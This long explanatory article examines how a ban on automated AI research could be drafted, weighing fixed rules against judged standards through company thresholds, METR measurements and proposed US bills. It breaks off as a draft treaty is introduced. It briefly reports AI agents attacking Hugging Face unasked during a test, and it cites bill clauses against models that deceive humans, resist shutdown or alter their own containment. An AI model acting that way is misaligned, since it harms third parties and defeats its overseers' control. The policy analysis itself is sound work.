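# Fixed Rules or Case-by-Case Judgment: How to Write a Ban on Automated AI Research

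## What are bright-line rules, adjudicated standards and automated AI research?

A bright-line rule is a legal rule that applies based on a few facts lawmakers pick in advance, such as a number, a date or a listed act. A standard is a legal test in broad terms, such as "reasonable", whose meaning is settled only when someone applies it to a case. Lawyers have long argued about which form works better. The debate extended to artificial intelligence in 2026, when American legislators, treaty drafters and AI companies proposed texts that would ban or limit the use of AI systems to do AI research. There is no agreed test for when such use begins. A drafter can draw a line that anyone can check, or write a broad prohibition and leave someone else to interpret it.

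### Rules and standards

A traffic law can forbid driving faster than 55 mph, which is a rule, or require motorists to drive with reasonable care, which is a standard. A police officer can apply the rule with one radar reading. To apply the standard, the officer, and perhaps later a judge or jury, has to consider the traffic, the weather, the brakes and the bend in the road, and then decide whether the driver took enough care. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses almost the same pair of laws and locates the difference in what a citizen can know beforehand. A person with decent legal advice can tell whether an act is lawful under a rule before doing it, but often has to guess under a standard.

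A detailed law can be a rule or a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes how complex a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. A speed code with separate limits for lorries, night driving and wet roads is complicated, but it is still a rule because legislators set all the limits in advance. A requirement to take "reasonable care" is a standard, despite its simplicity, because most of its content is decided after people act.

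Montana once had the second sort of speed limit. Its highway law set no numerical limit during the day and required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. In March 1996 a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph, on a dry road with very little traffic, and gave him a ticket. The case reached the Montana Supreme Court. *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) reproduces the exchange in which the judges asked the Attorney General what speed would have been lawful there. He could not give a number and said it would depend on the conditions, the officer's judgment and perhaps eventually a jury. He also confirmed that the state's roughly 190 officers on the road had no specific guidelines for deciding what speed was too fast.

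The court struck the provision down because it gave drivers no fair notice of what it prohibited. The vote was four to three, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). The judges objected to punishing speed alone without stating what speed was illegal, but they did not object to the state's offences of careless and reckless driving, which are also standards. Montana then returned to a numerical limit of 75 mph on interstates, day and night, as the same newspaper reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

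Numerical limits also have faults. Legislators who set a speed limit of 55 mph want to prevent crashes, and they use speed as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk of a crash. The fit is never exact. A driver doing 60 on an empty, dry, straight road at noon breaks the law but endangers almost nobody. This is over-inclusion, where a rule catches harmless conduct. Under-inclusion is where a rule misses harmful conduct, such as driving at 54 on black ice in fog.

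Both errors would exist even if nobody paid attention to where the line was. But some people do, and they game the rule, which means keeping to its letter while defeating its purpose. A haulage firm might fit its lorries with limiters set to exactly 55 and draw up delivery schedules that drivers can meet only by holding 55 through rain, darkness and roadworks. Its lorries would never exceed the limit, but the roads would be more dangerous than before. Korobkin gives the example of a ban on noise above 100 decibels in residential streets at night. A selfish reveller can comply by playing his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour. Korobkin adds that such a rule can increase the bad behaviour it fails to cover, as people move their revelry to just inside the limit.

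In theory a standard avoids these problems, because whoever applies it can judge directly whether the driving was dangerous. But that person can misjudge, and so can drivers. Some will go too fast without realising it, and others will drive needlessly slowly to be safe.

Most real laws fall between pure rules and pure standards. Korobkin describes a spectrum, and laws move along it in both directions. If courts occasionally excuse a speeding driver who is taking a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit is still a rule, though not quite a pure one. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, the limit becomes a standard, even though it still states a number. Precedent moves laws the other way. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court decides that a flat without heating fails the test. Once later courts apply that decision to every unheated flat, the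 standard contains a small rule. Montana's speed law was also a mixture. It listed the facts that counted, including traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight and the width of the road. It did not specify how much each fact counted, so drivers could not work out a specific legal speed from the list.

An adjudicator is whoever applies a standard to a case. In the speeding example, the police officer makes the first guess and a court decides. An agency can also be an adjudicator, and it can add rule-like detail to a broad statute without a lawsuit by publishing guidance or granting permits before anyone acts. States that sign a treaty can assign the role to a treaty body, meaning a standing committee or a regular conference of the parties, or they can appoint an ad hoc panel of a few people to decide one dispute and then disband. These adjudicators differ in whether their decisions are binding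 and in whether later adjudicators follow them. The second difference matters here because "habitable" gradually becomes clear enough for a landlord to rely on only if there is a steady supply of cases and adjudicators follow earlier decisions.

### Automated AI research

Research on AI is mostly a cycle of experiments. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes code to try it, runs the code on many chips, reads the results and decides what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems do this work with little human direction. If they build systems that are better at research than they are, those systems can build still better successors, a loop called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

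People use the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In that sense the loop has already started, with human researchers still inside it. Connor Martin, a fellow at an American foreign-policy institute, defines it more strictly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, as models using their own capabilities to build their successors and no longer needing human adjustments. A ban on recursive self-improvement would cover current practice at the leading companies under Amodei's definition, but might not cover anything yet under Martin's.

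The worry is that AI could improve faster than people can oversee it. AI systems can work around the clock and in large numbers, and each improvement may shorten the wait for the next. The people who test models, study their inner workings and write laws about them do not automatically speed up to match. At some point companies could be training systems that nobody has had time to understand. Amodei fears that RSI, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Martin goes further, arguing that once models are more capable than the people who design them, people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. That isn't true by definition, since people routinely supervise others who are more able than they are. The more modest claim that fast progress may leave too little time for oversight is enough to explain the alarm.

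In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test run by OpenAI, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei gives this as his second reason for slowing down. The attack was a failure of control and had little to do with automated research, so it supports one half of the worry, that companies cannot yet rely on keeping their systems within bounds. The other half, that research will accelerate enough to make this much worse, is a forecast.

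### The calls for restraint

The best-known statement of the worry is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 soon after. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, and that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

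The signatories asked for a way to slow or pause AI, but Stan stressed that the letter was not a call to do either at that moment. The letter also left the mechanism open, without defining "automated AI development", setting a threshold or proposing an adjudicator. The signatories' personal comments differ in emphasis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the loop to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race. The letter's vagueness probably helped attract so many signatories from rival firms, but it postponed every question about drafting.

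Heads of state and government followed in the week the UN General Assembly opened. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. The leaders called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and for UN members to explore a new international institution. That institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Thresholds suggest bright lines, but the leaders did not specify any, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting of states. The call does not mention automated AI research.

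The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, found this too weak. Its president, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement (RSI). Four days later its policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to the leaders' call in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. He wanted binding oversight, and pressure on companies to limit their use of RSI until research had made it safe. Aguirre's ban would stop a company from building a system that could improve itself, while Brakel's would allow the system to exist but restrict what the company does with it. Brakel's version also sets a standard, that the safety research be complete, without naming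 anyone to decide when it has been met.

### The case against a ban

Many people who accept the danger still reject a ban, partly because it could delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If AI-run research brings such cures sooner, a ban would harm people who would otherwise have been cured in time, even if nobody can identify them.

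Another reason is rivalry, above all with China. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a stop or pause in AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. A ban that bound only American firms would give the advantage to whoever ignored it. The obvious remedy is a treaty, but at the same General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

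A ban would also be hard to enforce, because AI research takes place on computers inside private buildings, and a program written by a machine need not look any different from one written by an engineer. Amodei treats the difficulty of verifying compliance as a serious obstacle to any deal with authoritarian governments. Brakel, who is on the other side of the argument, concedes something similar when he asks countries to invest in hardware verification technology that a future agreement between the United States and China would need. Martin reports a general, fatalistic belief in the industry that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will.

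Amodei runs a company that profits from continued development, so his arguments should be checked, though not dismissed. He argues mainly against a halt to all AI development. A ban on automated research alone would sacrifice fewer of the benefits, because human researchers could keep improving models, and Amodei himself favours legal speed limits to prevent full RSI. Critics who want a complete stop think such half-measures are hopeless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to easing off the accelerator while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing to do is stop the car.

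The rivalry argument is also somewhat weaker against an agreement that binds both sides, provided each can check the other's compliance. Whether they can depends partly on how the agreement is worded. Inspectors can count chips or read a log of experiments more easily than they can establish that a laboratory has "greatly accelerated" progress. But a laboratory can also work around a numerical limit more easily than a broad standard.

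## Where does the use of AI in AI research become automated AI research?

The leading AI companies already use AI throughout their research, so a ban has to distinguish permitted use from automated research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now direct and review code written by an AI system instead of typing it themselves. No single event separates this from a laboratory where AI does the research. Tools that finish a line of code came first, then tools that write whole programs, then agents that run experiments and choose the next one, and a laboratory may use all three on the same day.

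A legal definition could be based on how much of the research AI does, how closely people direct it, how much it speeds up progress, or what it produces. These criteria put the boundary in different places.

### Five test cases

The five cases below are invented examples, set in one imaginary laboratory that trains large AI models.

- Case A, accepted code: an engineer working on the training pipeline, the software that trains the laboratory's models, accepts a block of code that an AI assistant wrote.
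- Case B, overnight tuning: AI agents run a thousand experiments overnight, each with slightly different training settings, and a human picks the winner in the morning.
- Case C, new algorithm: agents devise a new training algorithm and test it. A human only approves the merge, the step that adds the code to the laboratory's main codebase.
- Case D, safety research: agents with little human direction study how to make models safer, and their results also speed up training.
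- Case E, cheaper product: agents with little human direction make a product cheaper to run. This frees computing power, which the laboratory then spends on research.

Most people would call the accepted code ordinary programming and the new algorithm automated research. Overnight tuning is harder to classify, because laboratories used simple scripts to search through training settings long before they had agents, and nobody thought of those scripts as researchers. In the last two cases, the agents speed up AI research only as a side effect.

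### The share of the work

A law could cap the share of research that AI may do, but legislators would have to choose a unit of work. Lines of code are the easiest to count, because companies record every change to their software. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

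Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate what eight times the code meant for research as a whole, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job (Kwa, 2026). In all his models, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a machine can produce lines with almost no effort, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Someone could therefore use the same records to claim an increase of eight times or of a little over two.

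Counting code also leaves out most of what researchers do. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that each one per cent gain took people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. A count of finished code would include only the ideas that worked. If agents did nearly all the research for a new algorithm by testing hundreds of ideas, and the successful one took 40 lines, their work would barely register in the year's code.

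If a regulator counted experiments instead, a thousand small overnight tuning runs would far outnumber the few experiments that people designed with care. AI's share would rise to nearly 100% even if the human researchers worked as much as before. Whichever unit the law uses, the company holds the records and decides what to log as an experiment or a change.

### The degree of human direction

A law could instead try to measure how closely people direct the work. An inspector would ask who chose the question, designed the experiment, interpreted the result and approved the change. Some of the evidence may soon exist, because Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. The plan is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. An outside inspector would still need the company's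 permission, or a legal power, to read the logs.

Logs record that a person approved something, but not how much thought went into it. The engineer who approves the new algorithm in case C might spend a week checking it or half a minute, and the log entry would be the same. If the law requires only human approval, the laboratory complies either way. Requiring "meaningful" approval would make the law a standard rather than a fixed rule, because someone would have to judge each case.

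Conversely, a researcher could have an original idea, write a detailed plan and leave agents to carry it out for a week. The log would show very little human involvement, although the researcher supplied most of the science.

Legislators might prefer to limit how long agents can work between human checks. A limit in hours is easy to verify, but it would be hard to choose one that lasts. METR tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it his favourite single benchmark because it concentrates on the coding and research tasks that could start a feedback loop. He notes that the horizon has been growing faster since 2024, and that many people expect the growth to speed up further because a system that can plan and correct its errors over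 several weeks of work should also manage several months. A limit that suits today's models could therefore go out of date quickly. METR has also reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Time horizons are test results, so they show how much work a company could leave unattended rather than how much it does.

### The speed-up

People worry mainly about speed, so a law based on the speed-up would be closest to its purpose. But "speed-up" can mean several quantities, which can differ by a factor of five or more in the same laboratory.

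People can report how much faster AI makes their work, or how much more valuable. In a METR survey published in May 2026, participants reported a median speedup of three times, but an increase in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the tasks they did faster may not have been worth much. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

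A stricter measure is "serial labor acceleration", which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company has a fourfold acceleration if using AI is as valuable to it as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The pace at which the models improve matters most for oversight, and it rises much more slowly than researchers' productivity.

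Two METR researchers and seven other economists set out simple models of the connection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). METR wants such models because its risk estimates depend on whether AI capabilities will accelerate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, goes through a calculation of this kind in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

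Numbers from Anthropic's policy illustrate the first step. Suppose that in a normal year companies triple the computing power they use to train models, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. Together these multiply effective computing power by nine. To double the rate of progress, a company must make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for other causes.

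The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter about equally, in a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which Cotra thinks brings the labour needed today to perhaps ten times the old amount. She calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve, but this is weak support because people tend to overrate AI's help.

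The gap between labour and progress matters for drafting a law even if the figure of ten is wrong. A law might forbid AI to "double the speed of research". If speed means researchers' labour, then on the same assumptions a company would break the law when discoveries came about 41% faster and models improved only about 21% faster. If it means the progress of models, the company could increase its research labour many times over before breaking the law.

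All these measures compare research done with AI to research done without it, and research without AI is becoming rare. METR runs experiments that compare developers' work with and without AI. In February 2026 it reported that some developers were withholding from the experiments the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The results therefore probably understate the benefit, and METR expected the problem to get worse as models improved.

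### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to measure a company-wide speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time posts spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

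METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's public evidence comes mainly from an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' general capability. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

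A threshold of two would be hard to enforce with an instrument like this. The equivalent for a 55 mph speed limit would be a radar gun that could read the same car's speed as anywhere from 30 to 80 mph, depending on its settings.

METR also had to decide how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors, a reason that a regulator would hear often.

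Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR's figure also describes a whole company over a year, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular experiment is lawful. None of the five test cases would double a company's progress alone, but hundreds of similar projects together might. A law based on the total would need a rule for deciding which of them should stop.

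### The kind of output

A law could list what AI may not produce, such as new training methods, training data, chip designs or evaluations (tests of what a model can do), instead of measuring speed or supervision. A company would usually know before starting a project whether its output was on the list. A regulator would rely mainly on project plans and code as evidence. For chips, it would also need records from the firms that design them, which often don't train large models.

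The list covers too much. An AI assistant that corrects a typing error in the training pipeline has worked on a training method. Deleting duplicate documents from a text collection and inventing a million mathematics problems for the next model both count as producing training data, although only the second is much like research. Evaluations are even harder to classify, because legislators who worry about dangerous models presumably want more and better tests, but a laboratory can also use a good test as a training target.

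The list also misses work that helps AI research but is labelled as something else. It doesn't cover the safety research in case D if the law goes by a project's purpose rather than its results. Almost no list would cover the cheaper product in case E, yet its effect could be large. If the laboratory uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers and 40% for research, and the agents halve the computing power needed to serve customers, the laboratory can raise research's share to 70%, an increase of three quarters. By Cotra's formula, that much extra computing power for experiments would make discoveries come about 32% faster with no extra labour.

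The table shows how the measures would sort the cases, assuming for the speed-up measure that someone could isolate the effect of a single project. METR's company-wide estimate does not do this.

| Case | Share of work | Human direction | Speed-up | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted code | Caught, if the unit is lines of code | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| B, overnight tuning | Caught | Unclear: a human picks the winner | Probably missed | Caught |
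| C, new algorithm | Caught | Unclear: a human approves the merge | Caught, if the gain is large | Caught |
| D, safety research | Caught | Caught | Caught, if the gain is large | Depends on whether purpose or result counts |
| E, cheaper product | Missed, as product work | Caught, unless the law exempts product work | Caught, if the gain is large | Missed |

Tests of output and speed give almost opposite results for accepted code and the cheaper product. The output test forbids the trivial case and allows the one that might matter, while the speed test does the reverse. Even for the new algorithm, the clearest case of automated research, the result under one measure depends on how much a human's approval counts.

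### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have already tried to write definitions of this kind. Their safety frameworks set capability levels at which a company should take extra precautions, and two of the largest companies define such levels for AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" when its effect, compared with 2024, is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI must then tighten its security. The definition gives no number, and people could disagree about how good a mid-career engineer is.

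The "Critical" level has two alternative tests. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which again takes judgment. The other is numerical, and a model meets it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example) and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The fraction is exact, but "generational" and "several months" are not. By the time the company had measured several months of such progress, much of what the threshold is meant to prevent would also have already happened. OpenAI itself calls this test a lagging indicator.

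OpenAI created the self-improvement category in April 2025 by splitting up an older one called "Model Autonomy". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had a section on tests for "High" self-improvement.

Critics object that OpenAI evaluates its own models for self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside bodies helped to evaluate the earlier GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none evaluated it for self-improvement. It also criticizes OpenAI for having no criterion for "superhuman". A better definition would not resolve the first objection, because OpenAI would still be the one applying it and has an interest in the result.

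Anthropic's policy, in its July 2026 version, sets a threshold with more numbers, which can be met in two ways. The first is that models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration. The figures are fixed, but applying the policy still requires judgment about what counts as "plausible", "substantial" and "likely".

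OpenAI's threshold is five times the pace of 2024, while Anthropic's is twice an earlier pace. OpenAI calls for a halt once its threshold is met. Anthropic recommends that any developer past its threshold make a strong argument that its systems are safe, but it does not promise to follow that recommendation regardless of what its competitors do.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Under its current test of substitution, models must replace the entire research staff, a much higher bar than replacing junior staff. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the entry-level threshold, and that doing so took more subjective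 judgment than it liked.

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy and described the acceleration test as two years of progress in one. Readers noticed that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress. In July it decided that the test would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It also remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

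Anthropic had to apply the new wording within weeks. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less firm, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was over two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

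METR had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the test of dramatic acceleration. A few days later, Cotra read the policy alongside METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already met the test.

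## What would the current proposals ban, and who would decide?

Anthropic can revise its threshold at any time, and it alone decides what happens when the threshold is crossed. A law or treaty would give those decisions to someone else. Members of Congress, a research institute and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed limits. Some of these proposals would restrict systems with certain abilities, and others would restrict kinds of research, amounts of computing or how soon a company may use a new model.

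### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. It would ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two alternative definitions: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), released earlier that month, was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the summary's wording covers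 today's leading models, but would find that harder to argue under the definition Stan describes.

The bill covers automated research in a separate prohibition, on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one such characteristic, and deployment includes use inside the company. The bill lists six characteristics. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

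The first characteristic is a capacity, so it applies however the system is used. A dental company that used a leading model to sort its patient files would be deploying a system that can accelerate AI research, and a laboratory that kept the same model away from its own research would still possess one. Developers also can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, and by then they have already developed it. The sponsors' summary suggests a less strict approach to some dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, which companies would remove under the new federal agency's supervision. But removing a model's ability to do AI research would probably also remove much of its ability to program.

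The main objection to this clause is that it already covers models in use. Schlangen (2026) argues this in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. He quotes the sponsors, who said when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". He accepts that people could argue over whether METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the clause has no such qualifier for "automate".

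The verb "automate" is less clear than he suggests, because its object is "the process" of research and development. AI can automate many research tasks without automating the whole process. Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of runaway progress, distinguishes between delegating a task, automating a task and automating a process, and says that none of these is the same as faster progress. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's models would qualify if a court read "automate" as covering any substantial part of the work, but not if it required the whole process. The bill's wording gives some support to requiring the whole process,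 because the words "or greatly accelerate" would add little if automating a part were enough.

"Greatly accelerate" could refer to research labour or to the models' progress. AI may have multiplied research labour at Anthropic about tenfold, on Cotra's rough figures, while the models' progress has about doubled in speed. A judge would probably call the tenfold increase a great acceleration, but might not say the same of the doubling.

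The sponsors have said little that answers the objection. When they introduced the bill, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His comments came two months before Schlangen's article and addressed how broad the pause would be, not what "automate" means. The sponsors may not see covering today's models as a defect, since they cited those models' abilities as a reason for the bill.

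Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The penalties also cover attempts to "circumvent" the prohibitions, which would help prosecutors deal with people who game the rules. Schlangen notes that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An executive who had read METR's assessment and kept using the model would find it hard to claim ignorance of that risk, even if they sincerely believed that a doubling was not "great". Severe punishment under such a loose phrase also raises constitutional objections.

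The same bill contains a bright-line rule that would immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, which the official section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). That threshold would be easy to apply, but the pause would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department or shorten it by rushing the hiring, depending on its view of AI.

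Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, and a board of experts would advise the department. Officials and applicants would therefore work out much of the interpretation in private, before any court was involved. The six characteristics would be in the statute, so removing one would ordinarily take another act of Congress, but the department could add detail through its rules.

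The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. If it hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Two narrower bills

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" against RSI in the new Congress, which would apply until "we have better control on the situation". He thought it might attract some Republicans.

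When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The closest it comes to a definition is a clause about automating or greatly accelerating research. That clause is one item on a list in the full Act, which would also set up a department to write rules. Casar could make the bill skinny by keeping the clause and dropping the department. Federal judges would then have to work out what "greatly accelerate" means, one prosecution at a time, and someone would also have to decide when control was "better".

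Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would put an agency in charge. Khanna shared a summary with CNBC in late September, before introducing a bill, and *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it. The act would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve" and models that alter their own basic goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. A company could resume such work only once federal safeguards existed and the agency had approved the work. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report directly to it.

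A model that "recursively self-improves" could be one that changes itself or one that helps build the next model. In the new-algorithm case (case C), agents write an algorithm that the laboratory uses to train a successor, but the agents themselves don't change. If "self" means the individual model, case C is not self-improvement. If it means the company's line of models, the accepted code in case A might be a small instance of self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. A ban based on that definition would cover none of the five test cases, except possibly the safety research in case D, where agents work with little direction.

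Khanna's criminal offences are easier to apply than the ban itself. Employees would face penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for knowingly deploying a system without authorisation. Switching off logging is a definite act that leaves evidence. An engineer could obey these rules without deciding what counts as self-improvement, because the agency would have done so when it granted or refused the licence. An employee who deployed an unauthorised system by mistake would not commit the offence, because it requires knowledge, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill could punish an employee who was reckless.

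Narayanan supports a target close to Khanna's. He thinks people can stay in control even if AI does every well-specified task, provided that they still do the hard-to-specify work in between, which gives them enough chances to oversee the process. He sees the danger as coming when AI does that work too, which closes the loop and removes those chances. He argues that regulating this closed loop is more important and more tractable than regulating computing power or superintelligence. A loop with no people in it would be fairly easy to recognise, but a company could keep a few people in it at little cost, and a regulator would then have to decide how many chances for oversight were "enough".

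### The draft treaty

Both full bills would have the US government seek international agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Khanna consulted on his bill, has drafted one. Four of its researchers argue for such a deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The draft treaty would establish an international agency, the ISIA, and limit AI development in two quite different ways.

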